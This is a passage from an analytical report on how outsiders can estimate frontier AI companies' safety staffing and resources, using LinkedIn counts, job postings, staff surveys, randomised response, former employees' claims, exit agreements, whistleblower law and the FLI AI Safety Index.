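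Measuring precision on the list itself is therefore safer. An analyst could draw 100 names at random from the 373 and investigate each one. If 80 did safety work, precision would probably lie between 0.71 and 0.87, and with recall at 0.5 the corrected total would be roughly 530 to 650.

Recall is harder to measure because it depends on how many safety staff the search missed. The analyst needs a second source of known safety staff, such as the people named on a company's safety papers. If 60 of these people still worked there and the first search had found 30 of them, recall would be about 0.5. However, researchers who publish are easier to find than engineers who don't, so the true recall is probably lower. With precision at 0.8, a recall of 0.3 gives an estimate of 995 safety staff, or 9% of the workforce, while a recall of 0.8 gives the original 373.

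Even more elaborate statistical methods need good inputs. Schons and colleagues combined several searches with a prior assumption about how common skilled researchers are at firms of each size. For Anthropic they had keyword results but no assessments of individual CVs, and they estimated nine skilled researchers among 2,000 employees, with a range of 1 to 26. They called this implausibly low and attributed it to assumptions meant for consulting firms. They had assumed that, on average, 1% of staff at a firm of Anthropic's size would qualify, which is 20 people, and they halved estimates based on keywords alone. The estimate was close to what these assumptions would have given without any search, even though the three keyword filters had returned between 76 and 276 people.

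### Who is missed and who is wrongly included

Job titles do little to identify safety staff at some companies. According to Anthropic's careers page, *Join the team*, research and engineering hires all share the title "Member of Technical Staff". If the invented lab did the same, all 1,000 of its researchers would have that title, including the 80 who work on safety. Counting everyone with the title as safety staff would give a precision of 8%, and counting no one would give a recall of zero. The analyst has to rely on papers or on what people write in their profiles, so those who publish or describe their work in detail are more likely to be counted.

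Keyword rules can also exclude people who should be counted. One of Schons and colleagues' filters rejected profiles with words such as "management", "leader" and "chief", which were more common among people who weren't skilled researchers. The same filter could drop the head of an alignment team from a count of safety staff.

Some profiles are missing or out of date. *All at One Company*, a newsletter article, gives the example of Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who joined Anthropic but hadn't updated his LinkedIn profile since he worked at Tesla. Glass.ai's search of news articles could find someone so famous, but probably not an unknown engineer. Fast growth makes the problem worse. At Anthropic's growth rate in the year to September 2026, at least 22% of staff at any time had joined in the previous three months, and a search would miss all of them if new employees took three months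 to update their profiles. The safety share would then be too low if the analyst took total staff from the company's accounts. It would still be roughly right if the total also came from LinkedIn, because both numbers would be too low by a similar proportion.

People who leave a developer without updating their profiles inflate its count of safety staff. Safety researchers who move to a nonprofit may stay on the developer's list for months, and an analyst who doesn't check for recent departures will count them at both organizations.

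Contractors, fellows and bug bounty participants can inflate the share of safety staff if they are counted as safety staff but left out of the total. If 30 of the 373 people in Glass.ai's count were not employees, removing them would lower the share from 3.4% to 3.1%. But excluding fellows could miss valuable safety research. Three fellows who each stay for four months provide one year of work, so counting them as three permanent employees overstates their contribution threefold.

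Counting people also works badly for part-time safety work. If 100 engineers each spend a fifth of their time on safety, they do as much as 20 full-time staff, but a count will include either 100 people or none. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* states that its estimates leave out researchers who divide their time between alignment methods and ordinary benchmark tests.

Whether security and content moderation staff count as safety staff depends on the definition used. Someone with the title "security engineer" may protect a powerful model from theft or maintain the office network. Trust and safety teams may block requests for help with a biological weapon as well as remove spam. Including these staff could increase a count considerably, so an analyst who reports them separately lets readers decide whether to include them.

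### What job advertisements show

Job advertisements avoid some of these problems. Companies publish them in one place, and the text usually describes the work, so an analyst can often identify a safety post even if the person hired will have a generic title. Anthropic's *Join our team* page, for example, lists a "Software Engineer, Safeguards". That advertisement covers both San Francisco and New York, so the analyst still has to decide whether to count one vacancy or two.

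Job advertisements show whom a company intends to hire, not who already works there. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) point out that a team with 20 openings may be large and growing or may not exist yet. One advertisement may lead to one hire, ten hires or none. They found that in early March 2026 research made up 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI, while sales and related work made up 31% and 28%. They did not report a separate share for safety.

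*What frontier AI labs are actually building* (2026), an anonymous website, provides enough data to calculate safety's share of job openings. It collected more than 3,000 advertisements from 25 companies in May 2026 and sorted them into 14 categories. It counted 18 Anthropic roles in safety and alignment, 48 in trust and safety, and 25 in legal and compliance, which together made up 21% of the company's openings. This implies about 430 openings in all, so safety's share is about 4% if only safety and alignment roles count, 15% if trust and safety roles are added, and 21% if all three categories are included.

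The 21% is a poor measure of safety investment, and the website itself describes these roles as a cost of selling to large companies and governments. It also doesn't explain how it classified the advertisements, so even the 4% deserves little weight. The website lists six safety and alignment roles at Google DeepMind, about 9% of the company's openings. That is higher than Anthropic's 4%, but it is based on fewer than 70 advertisements, and two more or fewer safety roles would change it by about three percentage points.

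*Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future* sorts vacancies at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind into categories using an AI coding tool. Its author grouped AI safety with trust and safety and security engineering but counted alignment and interpretability as research, so neither category gives the share of vacancies that are for safety work. She concluded that Anthropic had the most open safety roles and that OpenAI's "safety" hiring was really traditional security.

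Studies that start from a list of safety jobs can't show what share of all vacancies those jobs represent. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI*, for example, covers three years of AI safety listings from a job board run by 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit. It finds that information security is an important skill at AI labs, which suggests that a count of safety staff could be much lower if it leaves out security.

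Even if every job advertisement were classified correctly, the advertisements wouldn't show what share of current staff work on safety. Suppose the invented lab, with 80 safety researchers among its 1,000 researchers, advertises 200 research posts, 30 of them in safety. Safety makes up 15% of its vacancies, but if it fills every post and nobody leaves, the safety share of its research staff rises from 8% to only 9.2%. If 30 safety researchers are leaving, the 30 safety hires would only replace them.

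The time an advertisement stays open also affects the result. Suppose a company opens five safety jobs and 45 others each month, and safety jobs take six months to fill while the others take two. On an average day there will be 30 safety advertisements and 90 others. An analyst who counted them that day would put the safety share at 25%, although safety accounts for only 10% of hires. Counting new advertisements over a year avoids this error.

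Tracking one company over time, with the same counting rules, removes some of the bias in these comparisons. 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* reports that safety-relevant listings fell at OpenAI over a year and rose at Google DeepMind. A fall in listings still has several possible explanations. The 708-role analysis, which found only seven research vacancies at OpenAI, suggests that the company's teams might be full, that it might be recruiting privately, or that it might have shifted from research to products. Private recruitment is especially likely for senior posts, which employers often don't advertise, according to 80,000 Hours.

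## Surveys of company staff

Profiles and job advertisements reveal little about how staff spend their working time, a gap that a survey could fill. An AI researcher can usually say how many hours they spent on safety work last month, how much compute their team requested and received, and whether managers postponed safety tests to meet a launch date.

Few employees know what share of their company's total compute goes to safety, so many would answer a survey question about it by guessing or repeating a number they had read. Anthropic staff might well give the published 6%, and an analyst could mistake their answers for confirmation.

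Questions about people's own time work better. Suppose a pollster asks a random sample of 200 of the invented lab's 1,000 researchers what share of their hours went to a defined list of safety tasks. The average answer estimates safety's share of staff time and counts part-time safety work, which headcounts measure poorly. If 80 researchers work only on safety and the other 920 do none, the estimate will usually fall within 3.4 percentage points of the true 8%.

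Compute is harder to survey because people use very different amounts. Suppose eight of the lab's 80 safety researchers use $100m of the $120m of safety compute and the other 72 share $20m. If the pollster asks all 80 whether they had enough, nine tenths of the answers will come from people who use a sixth of the compute.

Survey results depend on who replies. Suppose 80 of a lab's 1,000 employees are safety researchers. If 60% of them reply but only 30% of their colleagues do, 48 of the 324 replies will come from safety researchers, and the estimated safety share will be 15% instead of 8%. The same imbalance could make the lab look worse on a question about whether safety gets enough resources, since safety researchers may be more likely than others to report a shortage.

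### The surveys that exist

Nobody appears to have published a sound survey of frontier developers' staff about safety resources. The closest attempt is an anonymous questionnaire from AIWI, a nonprofit that campaigns for protections for AI employees. It is open to staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. Its listed topics are the concerns staff could raise, what stops them from speaking up, and how companies handle those concerns, so even reliable results would provide little information about budgets. Respondents don't have to name their employer, which protects them but makes it hard to calculate a response rate for each company.

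Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) invited 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society to take the survey reported in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, and 51 replied. Participants rated 50 statements about what AI companies should do on a scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree" (GovAI, *New Survey*). These ratings don't show what companies actually do, since someone who strongly agrees that a company should test its models may work for one that hardly does.

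### Anthropic's survey on AI use

Companies also survey their own staff. In early 2026, for example, Anthropic asked 16 employees whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic relied mainly on their answers when it argued in its February risk report that the model could not automate research. METR's detailed outside review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), concludes that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, although METR agreed on other grounds that the risk was very low.

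METR rated some of the survey's faults as minor and others as significant, meaning they made a claim meaningfully less certain. The table adds an equivalent for a survey about safety resources.

| Fault | METR's rating | Equivalent in a survey on safety resources |
|---|---|---|
| The lowest available answer was "<50% chance" | Significant | The lowest option is "under 20% of compute" |
| Staff may misjudge how AI affects their work | Significant | Staff guess what they could have achieved with more compute |
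| The title and wording hinted at the expected answer | Minor | The company calls it the "Safety Commitment Survey" |
| Anthropic questioned only those whose answers implied higher risk | Minor | Managers question only those who report a shortage |
| Only 16 people answered | Minor | The same |

Coarse answer options would be at least as big a problem in a survey on safety resources, where most of the disagreement is about shares below 10%. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting people enter any percentage.

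The small sample would matter more than it did for Anthropic, which wanted to know whether anyone thought the model had reached a threshold. Five of the 16 respondents (31%) initially gave an answer other than the lowest. Even if Anthropic had chosen the 16 at random from a large workforce, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 14% to 56%.

Anthropic followed up with those five and reported that they had misunderstood the threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, though it received only summaries of the conversations. But selective follow-up can distort a result even when nobody applies pressure. Suppose half of 100 employees think safety gets too little compute, and five people on each side misread the question. The mistakes cancel out, so 50 people report a shortage, which is the correct total. If the company then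 contacts only those 50, five will correct their answers, and the total will fall to 45.

One of the five participants never directly answered whether the model met the threshold, but Anthropic wrote that none of them believed it did. In its original review, METR objected that this counted a missing answer as a no. METR dropped the objection from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the text. Outsiders would probably not have found the error without METR's access to the company's correspondence.

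### Slack polls on productivity

Later in 2026, METR examined informal polls that Anthropic had run on Slack. The Indian Express reports that staff using the company's most capable internal model in October said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae (2026) describes the figure of 12 as an upper limit rather than an average. It also reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because staff had put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company to the same degree.

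If AI makes half of a project 12 times faster but doesn't speed up the other half, such as waiting for experiments to finish, the project takes 54% as long as before. It therefore moves only about 1.8 times as fast. For Anthropic as a whole, METR estimated that models were improving at about twice their earlier rate.

People also misjudge their own productivity. In a 2025 METR trial, 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks, with AI tools allowed on a random selection of them. According to the abstract, reproduced in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, the programmers believed that AI had cut their time by 20%, but it had increased their time by 19%. These tools are now old, so the 19% is weak evidence about current models, but the programmers' misjudgment is a reason to check self-reports against records.

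This objection applies less to a question about hours. People can report their hours from memory, whereas to estimate a productivity gain they have to imagine how long their work would have taken without AI. A company with time records, such as OpenAI's documented workweeks, could also check a sample of the reported hours. The objection applies fully to a question such as "How much more could your team have done with twice the compute?"

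Anthropic's surveys also show why the type of average matters. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that staff estimated a median gain of 2 times and a mean gain of 2.5 times from Opus 4.6, and a geometric mean gain of 4 times from Mythos. These averages can differ widely when a few people give very high answers. For answers of 1, 2, 2, 4 and 32, the median is 2, the geometric mean 3.5 and the mean 8.2. Staff estimates of how much extra compute safety needs could easily be as uneven.

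Todd adds that the heaviest users of AI were overrepresented among the respondents. METR (2026), a follow-up to the programming trial, had the opposite problem. More developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, which probably made the measured speed-up too low. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and suspected that this changed who took part. A survey on safety resources could similarly lose the people with the most to report, for instance if they feared that their managers would recognise them.

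Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, argues in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that surveys of staff and managers are currently among the best ways to measure productivity gains from AI, especially for models that a company hasn't released. It also criticizes Anthropic for releasing almost nothing about how it carried out its survey. A company could remove much of the doubt about its survey with little effort by publishing the questions, the number of people it invited and the number who replied.

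### Why an open letter isn't a survey

On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. A copy of the list (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) shows 867 named and 267 anonymous signatories that day. In early August, the programmer Simon Willison gave the total as 1,324 on his blog, so the count depends on when someone reads the page.

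A survey starts from a sampling frame, which is a list of everyone the pollster could select. The letter had no such list, so the percentage its signatures represent depends on which group of people is counted. Its 1,134 signatures equal about 10% of the 11,000 people Olson's column counted at four leading developers, but less than 1% of the workforce of Alphabet, Google's parent company, where most employees don't build AI models.

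No one counted refusals, either. An employee who didn't sign may have disagreed, disliked the wording, feared the consequences or never seen the letter. A survey's response rate at least limits how much the missing answers could change the result, but an open letter provides no such limit. If a pollster invites 400 people, 200 reply and 30% of those who reply report a shortage, the share among all 400 could still be anywhere from 15% to 65%.

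The risk of signing also depends on the cause. In an earlier letter, Google and OpenAI employees backed Anthropic in its dispute with the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth. Engadget reported that about half of the more than 450 signatories withheld their names, compared with 24% for "Pacing the Frontier", which several company leaders signed. The leaders' support may have made signing safer, and may also have pressured some staff to sign.

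If an open letter's organisers verify that signatories are current employees, as Engadget reports they did for the earlier letter, the number of signatories is the minimum number of employees who were willing to support the text. But "Pacing the Frontier" is about the speed of AI development, and a signature doesn't show whether someone's team has enough compute for safety work.

### Protecting respondents with randomised response

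Staff may not trust a promise of anonymity, especially if they work in small teams or own shares in the company. AIWI, for example, promises to collect no metadata, but also says it looks for impostors by monitoring metadata on how people complete the survey. Randomised response, which the statistician Stanley Warner proposed in 1965, protects people even if their employer sees their answers.

The pollster picks a sensitive statement, such as "My team received less compute for safety than managers had promised". Each person tosses two coins in private. Anyone who gets two heads answers "yes" or "no" to whether the opposite statement is true, that the team did not receive less than promised, and everyone else answers for the original. Nobody else knows which statement a person's "yes" refers to, but the pollster knows that the probability *p* of answering for the original is 0.75.

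If *π* is the true share of people for whom the original statement holds, the expected share of "yes" answers is:

**yes rate = p × π + (1 − p) × (1 − π)**

Solving for the true share gives:

**π = (yes rate − (1 − p)) ÷ (2p − 1)**

If 40% answer "yes", the estimate is (0.40 − 0.25) ÷ 0.5 = 30%.

The coin tosses make the estimate less precise. With *n* respondents, the 95% margin is:

**1.96 × √(yes rate × (1 − yes rate) ÷ n) ÷ (2p − 1)**

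With 200 respondents, the margin of error is about ±14 percentage points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 44%. A direct question, answered honestly, would have a margin of about ±6 points. To match that with randomised response, the pollster would need more than 900 respondents, which is nearly every researcher at the invented lab. With 16 respondents, as in Anthropic's survey, randomised response would have a margin of ±48 points.

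A higher *p* improves precision but weakens the protection. The table assumes 200 respondents and a true share of 30%. The last column gives the probability that the statement is true of a particular person, as judged by an employer who knows the true share and sees that person answer "yes".

| Probability of answering the original statement | 95% margin | Probability that it is true after a "yes" |
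|---|---|---|
| 1 (a direct question) | ±6 points | 100% |
| 0.9 | ±8 points | 79% |
| 0.75 | ±14 points | 56% |
| 0.6 | ±35 points | 39% |

At 0.5 the method fails completely, because half the answers will be "yes" whatever the truth is.

The method also relies on people following the instructions. Some may not trust the coins and answer "no" every time. If a random tenth of respondents did this, the yes rate would fall from 40% to 36% and the estimate from 30% to 22%. Randomised response doesn't correct for people who refuse to take part or for staff who don't know the answer.

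This method makes estimates less precise, so a pollster should keep it for questions that could get someone into trouble. Most people can probably report their hours in an ordinary confidential survey. For either kind of question, the pollster would need to draw a random sample from a full staff list, which only the company has.

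## Claims by departing employees and whistleblowers

Some insiders speak publicly about a company's safety resources, usually when they leave. They may claim a quantity, such as the number of safety researchers who quit, or an event, such as a decision to shorten a test. They may also offer a judgement, as Jan Leike did when he left OpenAI in 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

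Other evidence can confirm or contradict a claim about a quantity or an event. A judgement also depends on how much safety work the speaker thinks a company should do, so two honest colleagues can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether the company put safety second. Many statements combine factual claims with judgements. Leike also complained that his team had struggled for compute, which OpenAI's usage records could confirm or refute.

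### Kokotajlo's count

Daniel Kokotajlo worked on governance at OpenAI from 2022 until April 2024. That August, he said that about 30 people there had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and that only about 16 of them were left (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). By his count, about 47% had gone. OpenAI defines AGI as autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work.

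Kokotajlo had been a colleague of these people and still had friends working on AGI safety at the company. But at least ten of the departures that Goldman names came after his own, so he must have learned of them from friends or public announcements. He was therefore better placed to know the original number, 30, than the number remaining, 16.

OpenAI did not respond to Goldman before publication. Her article was updated a day later with a statement in which the company said it was proud of its record and believed in its "scientific approach to addressing risk". OpenAI did not dispute Kokotajlo's figures or offer its own. In 2026, by contrast, it told Olson that Glass.ai's count of safety staff was too low. Its failure to object in 2024 mildly supports Kokotajlo's figures.

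Press reports provide better support. Together they name 13 people who left, one fewer than Kokotajlo's total. Goldman names ten, including Leike and co-founders Ilya Sutskever and John Schulman. Three months earlier, Fortune (2024) had reported the exits of Kokotajlo himself, William Saunders and Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI reportedly fired for leaking.

The totals are also plausible. The Superalignment team had roughly 25 members when OpenAI closed it in May 2024. Adding the five people who had already left (Sutskever, Leike, Kokotajlo, Saunders and Aschenbrenner) gives 30, and subtracting the eight who left afterwards gives 17. The match is this close partly by luck, because Kokotajlo worked on governance and others on the list may also have belonged to different teams. A later count from company websites, published on the Effective Altruism Forum, found 15 technical safety researchers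 at OpenAI in 2025.

The evidence that about 14 people left is therefore good. It is less clear how much OpenAI's safety work shrank. Kokotajlo counted how many of an original group remained but gave no figure for new hires. If OpenAI had recruited ten AGI safety researchers in the same months, it would have had 26 rather than 16. His count also excluded people working on the safety of existing models, and he said some of the remaining researchers had moved to teams where they could continue similar projects.

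OpenAI was also growing quickly, from 770 employees in November 2023 to 1,700 about a year later, according to Obsolete's *End of an Era*. Thirty AGI safety staff would have been 3.9% of the first total, and 16 would be 0.9% of the second. If OpenAI had replaced everyone who left, the share would still have fallen to 1.8%, so the company's growth lowered it by about as much as the departures did.

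Kokotajlo's explanation for the exits is weaker evidence than his count. He thought people were "individually giving up" as OpenAI turned towards products, but he could not speak for all of them, and Aschenbrenner apparently did not leave by choice. Kokotajlo also described a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on risks. An analyst could test part of that claim by counting OpenAI's safety papers before and after, although the count might fall because there were fewer people to write them.

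His figures changed as other outlets repeated them. In October, Fortune (2024) wrote that it "had become clear" that around half of OpenAI's "safety-focused staff" had left, without naming Kokotajlo or limiting the claim to AGI safety. Obsolete changed this to "more than half", which would require at least 16 departures out of 30. Tech.co's *Half of OpenAI’s Safety Team Quit as Concerns Over AGI Mount* applied the numbers to the Superalignment team and described Kokotajlo as a former member of it. All these articles rely on one interview, though a reader who found them might think that several sources agreed.

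### The departures of 2026

Three researchers who left in 2026 received wide coverage, and none of them gave a figure for safety staff, money or compute.

Mrinank Sharma led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team until February. In his farewell letter, *Why I Left Anthropic*, he wrote that the organisation constantly faced "pressures to set aside what matters most", and that he had seen how hard it was to act on its values. These are judgements, and he made similar ones about himself and society. The letter's few concrete claims are favourable to Anthropic. For instance, he said he had helped develop defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism and put them into use. A footnote cites two internal documents where he discussed the pressures in more detail, but confidentiality agreements prevented him from sharing them.

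Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same month, after two years as a researcher. Her New York Times essay, which DT Next republished, is about advertising in ChatGPT. She expected the company to follow its advertising rules at first but feared that the need for revenue would later lead it to override them. She also cited reports that OpenAI already optimised for daily active users. The essay does not discuss safety budgets or staffing. Mint's column on the Glass.ai count still cites Hitzig and Sharma as former staff whose statements support its criticism. It also presents her cautious remark about user numbers as a warning that OpenAI was putting engagement above users' welfare. Neither Hitzig nor Sharma said anything that would confirm the count.

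Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, for three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race towards AI that improves itself. In his thread, which appears in Turkish in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, he wrote that many people at OpenAI had not taken in the risks, while Anthropic understood them but raced anyway. He thought both companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, but he did not call it fake, as The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out.

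Coxon's interviews contain the closest thing to a claim about resources, and it favors Anthropic. He told Mills (2026), for *Scoop*, that he had not seen the company compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he worried that a company under pressure to race would eventually have to "cut corners". According to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, which relays a Wall Street Journal interview, he also found Anthropic's safety efforts sincere. Using his resignation as evidence that Anthropic spent little on safety in 2026 would contradict his own account.

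Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and wrote that Anthropic was "trying its best" but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. The lack of a plan may mean that the problem is hard, that the company spends too little on it, or both. Nine days after Coxon resigned, Anthropic published an estimate of how much of its compute went to safety. None of the three departing employees had given such a figure.

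### Who speaks and who keeps quiet

Dissatisfied employees are more likely to leave, and more likely to speak publicly after they do. Suppose that 24 of the invented lab's 80 safety researchers think it invests too little in safety and the other 56 are content. In one year, six of the 24 critics leave, as do seven of the 56 others. Three of the six critics who left then speak publicly, along with one of the seven others. Critics make up 30% of the safety staff but 75% of the people outsiders hear from.

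Legal terms that forbid criticism have the opposite effect. If they silence two of the three critics, half of the public statements will be critical. If they silence all three, outsiders will hear only praise. Outsiders can't infer the true proportion of 30% from either result, and there is no reason to expect the two biases to cancel out.

Owning shares in the company can also keep current and former employees quiet, because criticism may lower the shares' value. Coxon said he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic, since he left after four months and his first shares would have vested (become his to keep) after six. He still owned OpenAI equity, which could be a reason to criticise Anthropic, but he was at least as harsh about OpenAI. Moving to a competitor or starting one also creates an interest. Leike and Schulman joined Anthropic, a direct competitor of their former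 employer, and Sutskever founded another competitor.

Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that, besides Hubinger, two current Anthropic safety researchers backed Coxon's account, and one called it "broadly accurate". But Anthropic's leaders also warn of catastrophic risks, so agreeing with Coxon was probably safer than revealing how much compute a team had received.

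A departing employee may also want attention, though it is hard to predict who will get it. According to Lichtenberg, Coxon's post was viewed more than 100 million times within days, compared with 6.1 million for Leike's in 2024 and about 1 million for Sharma's in its first 48 hours. Of the three, only Leike had complained about a specific shortage. Lichtenberg attributes the difference in reach partly to public anger about data centers and partly to an "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a belief that seems more plausible the more often people hear it. A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, so an analyst should not give Coxon's post more weight than Sharma's because it got about a hundred times as many views.

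### OpenAI's exit agreements

For years, OpenAI's exit terms gave former employees a strong reason to say nothing. Kelsey Piper of Vox reported on 17 May 2024 that she had seen the agreement. According to her description, quoted in Willison (2024), it barred former employees from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, and even admitting that the agreement existed was a violation. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, which was probably worth millions of dollars.

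OpenAI told Piper that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. When she asked if this was a change of policy, a spokesperson replied that the statement "reflects reality", according to Vox (2024). The next day, Altman admitted in a post that the provision had existed but said he had not known about it. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces the post.

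Documents leaked to Vox a few days later cast doubt on Altman's account. mhlakhani (2024) quotes a termination letter, signed by a senior OpenAI executive, that required departing employees to sign a release within 60 days "in order to retain" their vested units. Business Insider reports that Altman's signature was on documents from April 2023 that set up the holding company for the equity and gave that company wide powers over it. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* concludes that he did know about the terms. Executives sometimes sign papers they have not read closely, so the signature proves only that he approved documents containing such terms. It does confirm that the terms existed, as the former employees had claimed.

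OpenAI then told Vox that it was releasing former employees from their non-disparagement obligations, unless the obligation was mutual, and would not cancel vested equity. Before that, an outsider could learn almost nothing from a former employee's silence, because former employees had the same reason to keep quiet whether they had seen a generous safety budget or a cut.

The release did not make internal figures public, because a separate confidentiality duty usually covers them. A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism, including pure opinion, whereas confidentiality applies to any internal information, even if it is favourable to the company. Someone bound only by confidentiality can say that safety came second but not that it received 3% of the compute. This may help explain why employees who left in 2026 offered many judgements but no figures. Sharma's footnote is direct evidence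 of this in one case.

### What whistleblower law protects

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, bars large developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. It covers employees whose job includes assessing or managing critical safety risks, so it would probably not have covered Coxon, who worked on pretraining. Employees must report to the authorities or to suitable people inside the company, so the act does not protect someone who gives a budget to a newspaper. A small safety budget also does not in itself break the law.

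Federal securities law covers more people but fewer kinds of wrongdoing. Companies may not use agreements to stop anyone from reporting a possible securities violation to the SEC, which pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1m. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 also protects employees of listed companies from retaliation for reporting suspected securities fraud.

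These laws are most useful when a company has published a figure. If a listed developer told investors that 20% of its compute went to safety and an employee knew the real share was 5%, the employee could report this and might receive a reward. A company that expects this has more reason to publish accurate numbers. If it has published nothing, there may be no false statement to report. Regulators also keep most tips confidential, so outsiders may never learn what an employee reported.

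### Whistleblowers in corporate fraud

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2007) is the best-known study of employees as a source of information about corporate misconduct. It examined all reported frauds between 1996 and 2004 at US companies with more than $750m in assets and identified who had exposed each one. Employees revealed 19% of them, more than industry regulators (16%), auditors (14%), the media (14%) or the SEC (6%). People with an explicit duty to look for fraud found only 35% of the cases before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and slightly more than half afterwards.

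In a later version of their paper, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) report that access to information and the prospect of a reward both made people more likely to become whistleblowers. Business Ethics (2010) quotes the conclusion that most employees "seem to lose from whistle blowing", except where they can bring a *qui tam* suit, in which a person who exposes fraud against the government receives part of the money it recovers.

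The 19% is the share of detected frauds that employees exposed. It does not measure how often employees who accuse their company are right, because the sample contains no false accusations. Employees who exposed 19 of 100 frauds would have been right 76% of the time if they made 25 accusations in all, but only 10% of the time if they made 190. The study's result on *qui tam* suits comes closer to measuring accuracy. Rewards led to more detection without increasing the number of frivolous suits, so a financial motive doesn't necessarily make a whistleblower less reliable.

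Employees are better placed than outsiders to detect fraud, and probably also to judge safety spending, because they see allocations that outsiders can't. But when someone alleges fraud, officials can investigate by demanding documents and applying a legal definition. No authority rules on whether a developer spent 3% or 8% of its compute on safety, so a mistaken claim may never be corrected.

### Testing a claim

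An analyst can assess a former employee's claim by asking whether the person had direct access to the facts, how specific the claim is, whether it goes against the person's own interest, whether documents support it, and whether an independent source confirms it. The table applies these tests to four claims.

| Claim | Direct access | Specific | Against own interest | Documents | Independent support |
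|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 14 of OpenAI's 30 AGI safety staff left (Kokotajlo) | Partly; he left before most of them | Yes | Partly | None public | Press reports name 13 |
| The Superalignment team got far less than 20% of compute (Kahn's sources) | Yes, for their own team | Partly; no exact share | Yes; some risked their jobs or shares | None public | Leike's public complaint |
| OpenAI's exit terms threatened vested equity (former employees) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Altman confirmed it |
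| Anthropic had not compromised safety to beat competitors (Coxon) | Limited; four months in pretraining | No | Yes; it weakens his case | None public | None |

Sources need direct access to the information behind their claims. A safety researcher who sees only her own team's compute is a good source on whether the team's requests for more were refused, but a poor one on the share of the company's compute that goes to safety. A manager who allocates chips would know the total, but may own more company stock and have more to lose by talking.

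Specific claims deserve more weight than vague ones, whether they come from former employees or from companies. Someone with a list of the requests could check a claim like "Managers refused 12 of our 20 requests between January and June." A claim like "We never had enough compute" is less informative because most researchers could use more, so it might be true at any company.

A statement that costs the speaker money is not necessarily a statement against interest, which is one that hurts the speaker's own argument. Kokotajlo told The New York Times in 2024 that he had refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, although he expected to lose equity worth about $1.7m. His refusal is good evidence that he was sincere, but sincere people can still get numbers wrong. Statements against interest include Coxon's remark that he had seen no compromise on safety and Kokotajlo's that some of his former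 colleagues could still do similar work. Speakers have little reason to invent such details.

Documents mattered most for the claim about exit terms. Until Vox published them, OpenAI could say that it had never taken anyone's equity, which was consistent with the clause being either forgotten or a deliberate threat. The 60-day deadline in the documents was much harder to reconcile with a forgotten clause.

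Outsiders can independently check claims about staff more easily than claims about compute. Anyone with an archive of public profiles could list the safety researchers OpenAI employed in January 2024 and count how many still worked there in August. A refused request for chips leaves no public trace, so outsiders can usually confirm the refusal only through a second insider, who may have heard about it from the first.

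## Safety indices and company questionnaires

Organizations that publish safety indices look for the same evidence on every company and turn it into a score, whereas former employees choose what to disclose. A widely reported example is the *AI Safety Index* (2026). The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that aims to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes it twice a year.

### How the AI Safety Index works

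The Summer 2026 edition assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment (six indicators), current harms (nine), safety frameworks (four), existential safety (four), governance and accountability (four), and information sharing (ten). Existential safety means preparing for AI that could match or exceed human abilities and escape human control.

The institute's staff gathered company documents, research papers, benchmark results and news reports up to 3 June 2026. They had also emailed the companies a questionnaire in April, and five of the nine answered. The staff sorted the evidence into grading sheets for seven outside reviewers. Each reviewer gave every company a letter grade in each domain that matched the reviewer's expertise. The institute converted the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. A company's domain score is the average of the reviewers'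 grades, and its overall score is the average of its six domain scores.

| Company | Overall score | Answered the questionnaire | Technical safety staff, as stated | Safety papers, 2023 to May 2026 |
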